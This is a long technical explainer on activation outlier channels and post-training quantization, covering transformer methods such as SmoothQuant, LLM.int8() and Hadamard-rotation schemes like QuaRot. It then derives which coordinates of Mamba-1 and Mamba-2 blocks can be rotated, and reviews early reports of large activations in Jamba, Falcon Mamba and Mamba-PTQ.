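# Outlier channels in Mamba and other state-space models: what quantization research found

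## Quantization, outlier channels and privileged bases: the background from transformers

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a neural network architecture for text and other sequences, in 2023. It is a state-space model, which reads a sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, use an operation called attention to look back over all earlier tokens, so the memory they need grows with the length of the text. Mamba's constant memory makes it a candidate for phones and other small devices, where engineers usually want to compress the model further.

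Quantization, a common way to compress a model, replaces 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit or 4-bit integers. Post-training quantization does this without retraining the model. It can apply to the weights, which stay fixed after training, and to the activations, which the network computes for each input. Labels such as W8A8 and W4A4 give the number of bits for weights and activations, in that order. For each token, a layer outputs a vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long, and each coordinate of that vector is a channel.

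Activations are harder to quantize than weights because a few channels carry values far larger than the rest. *Mamba-PTQ* (Pierro and Abreu, 2024) describes these outlier channels as a small percentage of channels whose range is consistently larger than the others'. Researchers had studied such channels in transformers for some years before anyone looked for them in Mamba, and most of the remedies later tried on Mamba were first developed for transformers.

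### How one large value spoils the others

The usual scheme divides every value by a fixed step and rounds the result. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, write it for N-bit integers as

q = round(x / Δ), with Δ = max|x| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where x is the original value, q the stored integer and Δ the quantization step. Multiplying q by Δ gives back an approximation of x. The scheme is symmetric because its range extends equally far on both sides of zero: from −127 to 127 at 8 bits, from −7 to 7 at 4 bits. Rounding can shift any value by up to half a step, whatever its size, so small values suffer most in proportion.

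If a token's four channels hold (100, 1, −1, 0.5), the largest value sets the 8-bit step at 100/127 = 0.79. The 100 is stored as the integer 127 and reads back exactly. The 1 and −1 are stored as 1 and −1, which read back as 0.79 and −0.79. The 0.5 is 0.63 of a step, so it rounds up to 1 and also reads back as 0.79. That is an error of more than half its size, and it makes the 0.5 indistinguishable from the original 1. At 4 bits the step would be 100/7, or about 14, and all three small values would become zero. Without the 100, the 8-bit step would be less than 0.008 and the errors would hardly matter.

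In the transformers that Xiao and colleagues examined, outliers were about 100 times larger than most activations. They estimated that this leaves an ordinary channel with two or three of the 256 levels that 8 bits provide.

An obvious fix is to use more than one step. In a linear layer Y = XW, X has a row for each token and a column for each channel. Per-tensor quantization uses a single step for all of X, per-token quantization gives each row its own step, and per-channel quantization gives each column its own. Xiao and colleagues simulated all three at 8 bits on OPT-66B, a transformer with 66 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 69.5% in 16-bit arithmetic. It fell to 33.1% with a per-tensor step and 32.9% with per-token steps, but stayed at 69.4% with per-channel steps. Per-token steps did not help because nearly every token had large values in the same channels.

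Per-channel steps for activations are inefficient on the hardware. Each output is a sum over input channels, Y_tj = Σ_i X_ti W_ij. A step for token t or output channel j is the same for every term, so a processor can sum the products as integers and multiply by the step once at the end. A step for input channel i changes from term to term, so the processor would have to apply it inside the sum, which interrupts the fast integer instructions that make quantization worthwhile. This problem does not arise for weights, because each output channel of W can have its own step.

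Steps also differ in when the maximum is computed. With static quantization, engineers run sample text through the model beforehand and fix Δ from the values they observe. With dynamic quantization, the program measures the maximum while the model runs. Static steps are faster, but the sample text may not match later inputs. Xiao and colleagues attribute a 0.8% loss in accuracy on the transformer BLOOM-176B to this mismatch.

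### Outlier channels in large transformers

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, examined why 8-bit quantization broke down as transformers grew. They counted a channel as an outlier if it had values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The rise looks sudden when plotted against model size but was smooth when plotted against perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so size may be only one of several factors.

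In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across the network, all of them in six channels. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier channels to zero, at most seven in any model, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random channels raised it by about 0.1%. A quantization method therefore cannot simply discard the outliers.

Their own method, LLM.int8(), multiplies the outlier channels in 16 bits and the other channels, which hold more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits, then adds the two results. On a model with 13 billion parameters, plain 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, and LLM.int8() brought it back to 12.45. However, LLM.int8() can run slower than the original model. Xiao and colleagues timed OPT-30B on short inputs at 343 milliseconds in 16-bit arithmetic and 388 with LLM.int8().

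Clipping, which uses a smaller step and caps the few largest values, did not help in a test on BERT, a small transformer from 2018. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports the test as part of a reproduction of work that Bondarenko and colleagues published in 2021. On a task with two possible answers, W8A8 quantization with a single step per tensor cut accuracy from 89.66% to 54.33%. Setting the step by the 99.9th percentile instead of the maximum lowered accuracy slightly further, to 50.54%, which is about chance. Keeping the sensitive layers in 16 bits restored it to 89.42%. Like the zeroing experiment, this result shows that the large values carry information the model uses, though it covers only one small model and one task.

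More recent models show the same pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSC*, measured how consistently outliers appear in the same channels in Qwen3-8B. They called a value an outlier if it exceeded five times the layer's mean magnitude, and divided the channels into groups of 16, 32 or 64. For each group, they took the tokens whose largest value passed the threshold and measured how often that value was in the group's most common channel for it. The share averaged 60 to 80% at the inputs to attention and 60 to 70% at the inputs to the feed-forward layers, the other main component of a transformer. If the largest value fell at random, one channel in a group of 32 would hold it only about 3% of the time. The average includes groups where few tokens pass the threshold, and in those groups a single channel can score high by chance.

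The figure was much lower, 20 to 35%, at the input to the down-projection, the last matrix of a feed-forward layer. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama3-8B. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) also observed in *OCGQuant* that outliers persist in the same channels across tokens. Outlier channels are therefore still stable enough for a method to prepare for them in advance, though less so at the down-projection.

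### Moving the range into the weights

SmoothQuant relies on this stability. It divides each activation channel j by a factor s_j and multiplies the matching row of the weight matrix by the same factor:

Y = XW = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W), with s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

The product does not change, and the division can be folded into the operation before the layer, usually a normalization, before inference. The exponent α controls how much of the range moves from activations to weights. At α = 0.5, the activations and weights of channel j have the same maximum absolute value, √(max|X_j| · max|W_j|).

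Suppose an outlier channel reaches 64, an ordinary channel reaches 1, and the weights in both rows reach 0.25. The factors are then 16 and 2. Dividing the activations by these factors gives maxima of 4 and 0.5, so their ratio falls from 64 to 8. Multiplying the weights by the same factors also gives maxima of 4 and 0.5, so their ratio rises from 1 to 8. The method therefore moves part of the unevenness from the activations to the weights.

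That is enough at 8 bits. On OPT-175B, plain W8A8 quantization reduced average accuracy on seven tasks from 66.9% to 35.5%, and Xiao and colleagues restored it to 66.8% with static per-tensor steps. But α had to stay within a narrow range on this model. Below 0.4 the activations remained too uneven, and above 0.6 the weights became too uneven. At 4 bits there are only 15 levels, so neither the weights nor the activations have much room for extra range.

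### Spreading the spike with a Hadamard rotation

A rotation deals with the large value differently, by mixing it into all the channels. In its normalised form, a Hadamard matrix is an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude. Orthogonal means that it preserves the length of every vector and that its transpose undoes it. For four channels the matrix is ½ times the array with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Applied to the earlier example, it gives the following:

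| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | 8-bit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 100 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Stored and read back | 100 | 0.79 | −0.79 | 0.79 | |
| Rotated values | 50.25 | 48.75 | 50.75 | 50.25 | 0.40 |
| Stored and read back | 50.35 | 48.75 | 50.75 | 50.35 | |
| Rotated back | 100.10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 | |

The largest value falls to about 51 and the step to 0.40. After the reverse rotation, the 0.5 comes back as 0.60 instead of 0.79. The total squared error drops to about an eighth of its previous value. Halving the step would normally reduce it to about a quarter, so the drop is partly due to luck with the rounding.

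Every entry of the normalised n × n Hadamard matrix is +1/√n or −1/√n, so multiplying by it turns a lone spike of size M into values of magnitude M/√n in every channel. With 4,096 channels, the spike shrinks by a factor of 64. Once M/√n falls below the size of the ordinary values, those values determine the quantization step, and shrinking the spike further helps little.

A rotation can also create an outlier. The same 4 × 4 matrix turns the even vector (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). Implementations therefore often flip the signs of randomly chosen channels first, which makes this unlikely in a long vector. According to the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), QuIP# was the first method to use these randomized Hadamard transformations, and it quantized only the weights of language models.

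Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) extended them to activations in *QuaRot*, largely without extra computation. The method relies on a property that Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) had proved in *SliceGPT* and named computational invariance. It concerns the residual stream, the running vector that each block of a transformer reads from and adds its output to. For any orthogonal matrix Q, one can multiply the embedding matrix, which produces the first vector, and every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the right. Every matrix that reads from the stream, including the final one that produces the predictions, is then multiplied by Qᵀ on the left. The stream now carries XQ instead of X, but the model's output stays the same because each reading matrix undoes the rotation.

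Between the blocks there is usually a normalization called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. A rotation does not change the length, so the two operations can change places:

RMSNorm(XQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(X)

RMSNorm normally multiplies each channel by a learned gain, and unequal gains do not commute with a rotation, so engineers must fold the gains into the weight matrix that follows before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean over all channels, which singles out one direction, the vector of all ones (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues fold this subtraction into the preceding matrices, after which the theorem applies to LayerNorm too.

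Inside a block, a feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each channel separately. Rotating before this function gives a different result from rotating after it, so no change to the weights can carry the residual rotation through. QuaRot therefore applies a Hadamard transformation just before the down-projection while the model runs, and builds the reverse transformation into the down-projection matrix. It treats queries and keys, which attention compares, in a similar way. A fast algorithm performs the transformation in about n log₂ n operations for n channels, compared with n² for an ordinary matrix product.

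At 4 bits, Ashkboos and colleagues report a perplexity of 83.12 for SmoothQuant and 6.10 for QuaRot on LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 5.47 in 16-bit arithmetic. Part of the gap arises because QuaRot's weights were quantized with GPTQ, which compensates for rounding errors, while SmoothQuant's were simply rounded. With simple rounding QuaRot reached 8.37, so the rotation still accounts for most of the difference. At 8 bits QuaRot's perplexity was 5.50, almost the same as the original.

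*DFRot* (2024) reports that random orthogonal matrices and Hadamard matrices work equally well as rotations with 8-bit activations. At 4 bits, Hadamard matrices do better, but on LLaMA models the gap disappears if the few tokens with massive activations (very large single values in the residual stream) stay in 16 bits.

The case for rotation depends on the number format, and is strongest when many channels share one scale. NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format for recent Nvidia chips, gives each block of 16 values its own scale, so an outlier coarsens the rounding of only the other 15 values in its block. Rotating the whole vector spreads that outlier into every block. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the rotation method QuaRot raised perplexity compared with simple rounding from 8.62 to 8.92 on Llama3.2-3B and from 10.07 to 10.25 on Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 19.25 to 18.12 on Qwen3-1.7B.

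### Privileged bases, and two claims to keep apart

If a rotation leaves a model's output unchanged, it may seem odd that individual channels stand out. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal quantities represent, discuss this in terms of a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. A word embedding has no privileged basis, because multiplying it by an invertible matrix and the following weights by the inverse gives an identical model with different coordinates. The paper also describes the residual stream of a transformer as having no privileged basis, and the hidden layer of a feed-forward network as having one.

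By this reasoning, a large feature in the residual stream should point in an arbitrary direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that such a feature would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d channels, the same dilution that a Hadamard rotation produces. But in a transformer with 200 million parameters, they found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual channels in a typical layer exceeded a magnitude of 6 at some point.

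To avoid depending on a threshold, they also computed the kurtosis of each token's activations across channels. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 3 for a Gaussian. Features that point in random directions should add up to a roughly Gaussian vector. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a fixed random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3. A value above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out.

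Elhage and colleagues then tested the invariance directly. They trained a variant whose normalization had a single gain for all channels, and rotated every matrix that read from or wrote to the stream. The test loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and barely changed. The same variant still had heavy-tailed activations in its original coordinates. Training had produced large values along particular axes, which they suspect was due to the optimizer. In this broader sense, training can privilege a basis even when the architecture treats all orthonormal bases alike.

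A linear layer computes the same function after its input is rotated, provided that its weights undo the rotation. This follows from algebra and holds for any weights, trained or random. The algebra doesn't require activations to line up with single axes, but they have been observed to do so in particular trained models. The channels of a trained model may therefore not be interchangeable in practice, despite the invariance, and the architecture may not need the outliers to be in the channels where they appear.

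The invariance makes a Hadamard rotation harmless in exact arithmetic, but the rotation is useful only because outliers align with the coordinate axes. If activations already pointed in random directions, another random rotation would achieve nothing, because the largest of 4,096 Gaussian values is typically about four standard deviations both before and after it. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so a quantized model depends on its choice of axes even where the original did not.

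Alignment with an axis also does not show that a channel has a meaning. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but does not guarantee it. The zeroing experiments show that transformers need their outlier channels, but not what those channels represent. The most persistent outliers also do not necessarily appear where the architecture favours single channels. In Qwen3-8B, outliers stayed in the same channels most consistently at the inputs to attention, which come from the residual stream, and least consistently at the input to the down-projection, where each channel has just passed through its own nonlinear function. The learned gains of RMSNorm may explain part of this, since they rescale each residual channel separately before attention.

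## Which coordinates of a Mamba block can be rotated: the designs of 2023 and 2024

Rotations work in transformers because every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix, and a matrix can absorb a rotation. A Mamba block also has a matrix at each end, but it has operations between them that act on each channel separately, and rotating the channels there usually changes the model's output. Whether engineers can rotate a given tensor therefore depends on the operations just before and after it.

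### The Mamba-1 block in order

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes the original block, now called Mamba-1, and pt-sk's *mamba / code /model.py* is a short implementation of it. The sizes below are for a small model with 24 blocks and 768 residual channels, whose layers skeptric lists in *Mamba Lanugage Model Inference*. Vectors are rows, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors channel by channel.

The block first normalizes the token's residual vector r with RMSNorm:

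u = γ ⊙ r / √(mean(r²) + ε)

Here γ holds one learned gain per channel, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The input projection, a 768 × 3,072 matrix, then produces two vectors of 1,536 inner channels each:

(v, z) = u W_in

The vector v goes on to the scan, and z becomes the gate. A depthwise convolution gives each channel of v its own filter over the current token and the three before it, and a SiLU function follows:

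c_{t,i} = b_i + Σ_k w_{i,k} v_{t−k,i}, for k = 0 to 3

x = SiLU(c), with SiLU(c) = c / (1 + e^(−c))

The result x is the scan input. It also determines three of the scan's parameters:

(δ, B, C) = x W_x

Δ = softplus(δ W_Δ + b_Δ), with softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a)

B and C have 16 numbers each. The 48 numbers of δ expand into Δ, which gives every inner channel a positive step size. (This Δ is part of Mamba and has nothing to do with the quantization step.) The selective scan then updates the recurrent state h and reads from it:

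h_{t,i,n} = exp(Δ_{t,i} A_{i,n}) h_{t−1,i,n} + Δ_{t,i} B_{t,n} x_{t,i}

y_{t,i} = Σ_n C_{t,n} h_{t,i,n} + D_i x_{t,i}

The index i runs over the 1,536 inner channels and n over the 16 state entries of each, so the state has 24,576 numbers per block. All values of A are negative, which makes the exponential a decay factor between 0 and 1. The matrix A is diagonal in the sense that no state entry feeds into another. The skip term D_i x_{t,i} bypasses the state. All inner channels share B and C, but each has its own Δ, A and D.

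Finally, the gate multiplies the scan output, and the output projection, a 1,536 × 768 matrix, returns the result to the residual stream:

g = y ⊙ SiLU(z)

r ← r + g W_out

The two projections W_in and W_out hold about 94% of the block's parameters, so they matter most for compression.

A change of coordinates is free if the neighbouring weights can absorb it, leaving a network of the same form with the same output. For Mamba-1 the possibilities are as follows:

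| Tensor | Size | Changes the weights can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector r | 768 | Any rotation, once γ is part of W_in |
| Inner vectors v, z, x, Δ and y | 1,536 each | Permutations, the same one for all five |
| Low-rank vector δ | 48 | Any invertible matrix |
| B, C and the state entries of each channel | 16 each | Permutations, and rescaling B with the inverse applied to C |
| Gated output g | 1,536 | The same permutations; any other rotation has to run during inference |

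The entries for the residual stream and the gated output follow published methods. Most of the others are derivations from the equations above.

### The residual stream

Between blocks, Mamba has the same structure as a transformer with RMSNorm. Each block reads the residual vector only through W_in and writes to it only through W_out, so the computational invariance that Ashkboos and colleagues proved in *SliceGPT* also holds for Mamba. Rotating the residual vector by an orthogonal matrix Q changes the embedding matrix E to EQ, each W_out to W_out Q, and each W_in to Qᵀ diag(γ) W_in. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that the constant ε does not break this invariance.

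*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains stay in the normalization, the only rotations that generally preserve the network are signed permutations, which reorder channels and flip their signs. Channels whose gains agree in every normalization of the network are an exception, since a rotation can mix them freely. In five transformer checkpoints, Sweeney found up to 345 tied channels in a single layer but no pair tied in every layer. This part of the proof concerns only the normalization, so it should hold for Mamba too.

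*MambaQuant* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) and *LightMamba* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both rotate Mamba's residual stream in this way. The rotation is complicated by the fact that pt-sk's code reuses the embedding matrix to produce the predictions. After the change, the embedding is EQ and the prediction matrix is Qᵀ diag(γ) Eᵀ, where γ now stands for the gains of the final normalization. Unless those gains are all equal, the two matrices are no longer transposes of each other, so the model has to store both. In the small model, this adds about 39 million numbers to roughly 129 million.

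### Why the inner channels cannot be mixed

The convolution and the scan both apply a separate linear filter to each inner channel. Let F_i be the filter of channel i, which turns the channel's present and past values into one output. Suppose an engineer replaces the channels with mixtures v′_j = Σ_i M_ij v_i and is free to choose a new filter F′_j for each mixture. Later layers can undo the mixing only if the new outputs are the same mixtures of the old outputs:

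F′_j(Σ_i M_ij v_i) = Σ_i M_ij F_i(v_i)

Because the filters are linear, the left side equals Σ_i M_ij F′_j(v_i). The equation must hold for every input, including inputs where only channel i is nonzero, so

M_ij (F′_j − F_i) = 0 for every i and j.

Wherever M_ij is not zero, F_i must equal F′_j, so a mixture can combine only channels with identical filters. If all filters differ, each new channel is a single old channel multiplied by a constant, and for an orthogonal M that constant is 1 or −1. Sweeney's proof uses the same argument for RMSNorm gains, which are filters that only multiply a channel by a constant.

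Rotating channels before the scan and rotating back afterwards changes the result if the channels decay at different rates. Suppose two channels have fixed decays of 0.9 and 0.5. Without rotation, an impulse (1, 0) leaves a state of (0.9³, 0) = (0.729, 0) after three steps. Rotating first with the 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) divided by √2, turns the impulse into (0.707, 0.707). After three steps the first channel has decayed to 0.707 × 0.729 = 0.515 and the second to 0.707 × 0.125 = 0.088. Rotating back gives about (0.427, 0.302) instead of (0.729, 0).

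The first number is the average of 0.729 and 0.125, and the second is half their difference. Part of the impulse has decayed at the wrong rate, and part has ended up in a channel that should be empty. If the decays were equal, the difference would be zero and the rotation would do no harm.

In the real scan, two inner channels behave identically only if they have the same 16 values of A, the same D and the same step size Δ at every token. (B, C and Δ depend on x, but this dependence doesn't prevent a rotation of x, because W_x can absorb it.) In pt-sk's code, all channels start training with the same values of A, from −1 to −16, and with D equal to 1, but their step sizes already differ. Gu and Dao choose the bias b_Δ so that on its own it would give steps between 0.001 and 0.1. These steps give decay factors per token between 0.999 and 0.905 for the slowest state entry, and between 0.984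 and 0.202 for the fastest. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) accordingly describes every channel of Mamba-1 as having independent dynamics.

The linear filters would still allow a channel's sign to be flipped or its values rescaled, but SiLU does not. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) studies which matrices can pass through a channelwise activation function. For ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, these matrices are permutations combined with positive rescalings. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), the matrices for GELU and the sigmoid function are also products of a permutation and a diagonal matrix.

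The only invertible matrices that can be moved through SiLU are permutations. Suppose that SiLU(cM) = SiLU(c)M′ for every c. If only channel i is nonzero, with value s, then SiLU(M_ij s) = M′_ij SiLU(s). For small s, SiLU(s) is approximately s/2 + s²/4. Comparing the terms in s gives M_ij = M′_ij, and comparing those in s² gives M_ij² = M′_ij, so every entry of M is 0 or 1. Two ones in the same column would require SiLU(a + b) = SiLU(a) + SiLU(b) for all a and b, which is false. Each column therefore has at most one 1, so an invertible M must be a permutation.

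The gate further restricts rotation because it multiplies channel i of the scan output by SiLU(z_i) at each token. A rotation could therefore mix only channels whose gate values agree at every token. A permutation can pass through the whole block if the engineer reorders z, the convolution filters, A, D and the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices to match. But reordering channels doesn't help quantization, since the large values stay just as large.

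The small vector δ is an exception because it lies between two matrices with no nonlinear function separating them. Any invertible matrix can therefore be multiplied into the first and its inverse into the second. Xu and colleagues place one of their rotations there.

### Rotating the gated output during inference

The gated output g enters a matrix directly, so for any orthogonal H

g W_out = (gH)(Hᵀ W_out).

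Ashkboos and colleagues treat a transformer's down-projection this way in *QuaRot*. In Mamba, the gate prevents H from being merged into earlier weights, so the program has to compute gH for every token, which takes some time.

*Quamba* (Chiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies a Hadamard matrix at this point in Mamba-1. Its equations rotate the scan output y and omit the gate for simplicity. With the gate included, the rotation has to come after it. If y were rotated first, the result would be (yH) ⊙ SiLU(z) rather than (y ⊙ SiLU(z))H, and Hᵀ W_out would not undo the rotation. Xu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues also rotate the input of the output projection during inference.

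When the width of the vector is not a power of two, Chiang and colleagues factor it into a power of two and the size of a known Hadamard matrix. For a Mamba-2 model with 5,120 inner channels, Wei and colleagues built one hardware unit for 128-point transforms and another for 40-point transforms.

The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) recommends clipping the scan input x instead of rotating it, because x has only a few moderately large values, while the scan output has severe outliers. A second reason not to rotate x is that the block's algebra prevents folding either the rotation before quantization or the inverse rotation before the scan into the weights. Chiang and colleagues likewise object that existing rotation methods add computation at the scan input.

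### The state entries within one channel

Each inner channel also has 16 state entries, and older state-space models allowed far more freedom in choosing their coordinates. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), which introduced S4, a predecessor of Mamba, proves that for any invertible V the parameters (A, B, C) and (V⁻¹AV, V⁻¹B, CV) define the same map from input to output. The state is internal to the channel, so its coordinates can be changed freely as long as all three parameters change together.

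Mamba-1 stores only the diagonal of A, and V⁻¹AV is usually not diagonal. Take one channel with two state entries that decay by 0.9 and 0.5, and let B and C both be (1, 0). Three steps after an impulse of 1, the output is 0.729. Changing the state's coordinates with the same 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix turns B and C into (0.707, 0.707) and the decays into a full matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), and the output is still 0.729. Keeping the separate decays 0.9 and 0.5 for the new entries would instead give 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.427.

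The rotated model is therefore correct but no longer a Mamba model, because each state entry now feeds all the others. For 16 entries, this takes 256 multiplications per channel and token instead of 16. All inner channels also share B and C, so a single V would have to suit every channel's decays. If the 16 decays differ from one another, a V that keeps the state entries separate can only reorder and rescale them. Rescaling is possible because Mamba-1 applies no nonlinear function after the projections that produce B and C, so W_x can multiply an entry of B by any nonzero factor and divide the same entry of C by it.

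The state can still be rotated after the decay, where C multiplies it. Applying the same orthogonal matrix to both C and h leaves the sum Σ_n C_n h_n unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore rotate the state during inference as it leaves the scan, and fold the matching rotation into the weights that produce C. The scan still passes the state to the next token in its original coordinates.

### Mamba-2: one decay per head

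Dao and Gu changed the structure of A in Mamba-2. They group the inner channels into heads of P channels, usually 64 or 128, and give each head a single decay factor a_t per token, shared by all its channels and state entries. In their terms, Mamba-1 is the case P = 1. The input projection now produces B, C and Δ directly, together with x and z, and B and C then pass through a SiLU function. Dao and Gu also added a normalization between the gate and the output projection because larger models had become unstable in training.

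The state of one head is a matrix with N rows, one for each state entry, and P columns. With the step size included in B, the scan is

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + B_tᵀ x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

The number a_t commutes with every matrix. Let U be any rotation of the N state entries and R any rotation of the P channels in the head. If the program supplies B_t U, C_t U and x_t R, then

Uᵀ h_t R = a_t (Uᵀ h_{t−1} R) + (B_t U)ᵀ (x_t R)

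(C_t U)(Uᵀ h_t R) = C_t h_t R

The scan runs as before on the rotated state. Multiplying the state by C cancels U and leaves R on the output, where a later step can undo it. In the two-channel example, a shared decay of 0.9 gives (0.729, 0) with or without the rotation.

This is a derivation, but it also follows from an identity that Dao and Gu prove. For a whole sequence, they write the scan without its skip term as Y = (L ⊙ CBᵀ)X, where the matrix L contains the product of the decays between each pair of tokens. Replacing B and C with BU and CU leaves CBᵀ unchanged, and replacing X with XR turns Y into YR. In Mamba-1, each combination of inner channel and state entry has its own L, so neither step works.

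The rotations R and U work only within the scan, and R cannot extend across heads because different heads have different decays. This limits R's use for quantization. Over 64 channels, a Hadamard rotation can shrink a lone spike by a factor of at most 8, compared with about 72 over all 5,120 inner channels of a larger model. R also cannot be merged into W_in, because x passes through a convolution with separate filters and a SiLU before it reaches the scan. The SiLU on B and C prevents U from being merged for the same reason, and it also rules out the rescaling that Mamba-1 allows.

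A setting in the Mamba-2 code determines whether R commutes with the skip term. *Mamba2's Forward–Step D-Parameter Divergence* (2026) explains that D can be one number per head or one per channel. R commutes with D if there is one number per head, but generally not if each channel has its own. The article also reports a bug in which two parts of the code treated D differently. Tests with default settings could not reveal the bug because every value of D starts at 1. For the same reason, a rotation test on an untrained model would miss a problem with the skip term.

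After the scan, the gate again multiplies each channel by its own number, so the program has to undo R before the gate. A new rotation can follow the gate and the additional normalization. Wei and colleagues placed theirs after the normalization's gains, so the output is the same whether the gains stay separate or are folded into W_out. They kept the gains separate because folding them in increased the quantization error of the weights.

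Wei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the state-space layer of Mamba-2 cannot be rotated. They write the decay as an elementwise product, Ā ⊙ h_{t−1}, and argue that this product does not commute with a Hadamard matrix. That is true of Mamba-1 and of any rotation across several heads, but within one head of Mamba-2 all entries of Ā are equal, so the two operations commute. Their conclusion is therefore too strong algebraically, though the difference is smaller in practice because storing the state in rotated coordinates still requires rotating x, B and C during inference.

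## The first reports of outliers in Mamba, March to July 2024

The algebra of the Mamba block determines which coordinates engineers can rotate, but finding the large values requires measuring trained models. The first published observation of these values came from AI21 Labs, which was training a large model rather than compressing one. The company released this language model, Jamba, in March 2024. It combines Mamba layers with a few attention layers.

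### Loss spikes in Jamba

Jamba has 28 Mamba layers and 4 attention layers. It has 52 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for any one token. In *Jamba*, Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) report that versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained without special problems, but at full size the training loss repeatedly spiked. They traced the spikes to large activation values in "inner parts of the Mamba layers". The spikes stopped after they added RMSNorm to internal activations.

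This account is one short paragraph and a plot of the loss with and without the normalization. Lieber and colleagues give no magnitudes and do not identify the tensors, channels or tokens involved. Their report shows that large values occurred inside Mamba layers at this scale, but not whether they occurred in fixed channels.

Jamba's attention layers are unlikely to have caused its loss spikes, because Falcon Mamba, a later 2024 model with 7 billion parameters and no attention, also had them. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) report in *Falcon Mamba* that the spikes were unpredictable and grew worse at higher learning rates. They placed RMSNorm after B, C and Δ, the input-dependent scan parameters, and describe this as in line with Jamba's design. In their experiments, this kept the loss steadier than placing a normalization before the output projection, where Dao and Gu put it in Mamba-2.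 However, neither group reports measuring the activations, so the evidence linking large values to loss spikes comes from Jamba alone. Normalization can also steady training for other reasons.

In August 2024, AI21 Labs reported in *Jamba-1.5* that the outputs of certain experts and of the last Mamba layers grew gradually during training, for certain input tokens, to as much as 4 million. This did no harm in the BF16 number format used for training, but the FP16 format used by some inference software overflows at about 65,000. The developers added a small penalty on the mean square of the activations, which brought the maximum down to between 2,000 and 3,000 almost at once and had no effect on training quality. Since the extreme values appeared only for certain tokens, they resemble the massive activations of transformers more than outlier channels.

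### The measurement in Mamba-PTQ

Pierro and Abreu presented the first study of outlier channels in Mamba at a workshop in Vienna in July 2024, and called it preliminary. They ran Mamba models on part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the largest absolute value in each channel at the four linear layers of a block. They counted a channel as an outlier if this maximum was more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean. They plotted one layer of Mamba-130m, the smallest model, and reported similar results for the other sizes.

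| Linear layer | Input | Channels in Mamba-130m | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | Normalized residual vector u | 768 | Under 1%, mostly the same channels in every layer |
| x | Scan input x | 1,536 | Under 1%, no regular pattern |
| dt | Low-rank vector δ | 48 | Almost none |
| out | Gated output g | 1,536 | Under 1%, no regular pattern |

The paper calls the measured values "pre-activations", which often means a layer's outputs. The results make more sense if the values are inputs, because the first layer's input comes from the residual stream, where one would expect the same channels to recur.

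One percent amounts to at most 7 channels at the input projection and 15 at each of the two wider tensors. The criterion itself keeps these numbers low, because outliers inflate the standard deviation they are measured against. No more than 1/36 of any set of numbers can lie six or more standard deviations from their mean. If Pierro and Abreu computed the deviation across the channels' maxima, which the paper does not specify, at most one of the 48 channels at the dt layer could have qualified. Two equally large channels there would both have gone uncounted, so the near absence of outliers at that layer is weaker evidence than it appears.

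The criterion is also looser than the one Dettmers and colleagues used for transformers, which required a channel to have large values in many layers and at many token positions. Mamba-PTQ requires only one large value at one token. In a plot of maxima, a channel with large values throughout the text looks the same as a channel with one spike.

### Recurring residual channels, irregular inner channels

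The model's structure explains at least part of the contrast between the input projection and the other two layers. All blocks share one residual stream, so residual channel 300 is the same coordinate in every block, and a large value stays there unless a later block cancels it.

Inner channels have no such connection between blocks. Each block computes its own 1,536, and an engineer can reorder them freely within a block, so an inner channel's number is arbitrary. Even if every block had a stable set of outlier channels, there would be no reason for their numbers to match across blocks.

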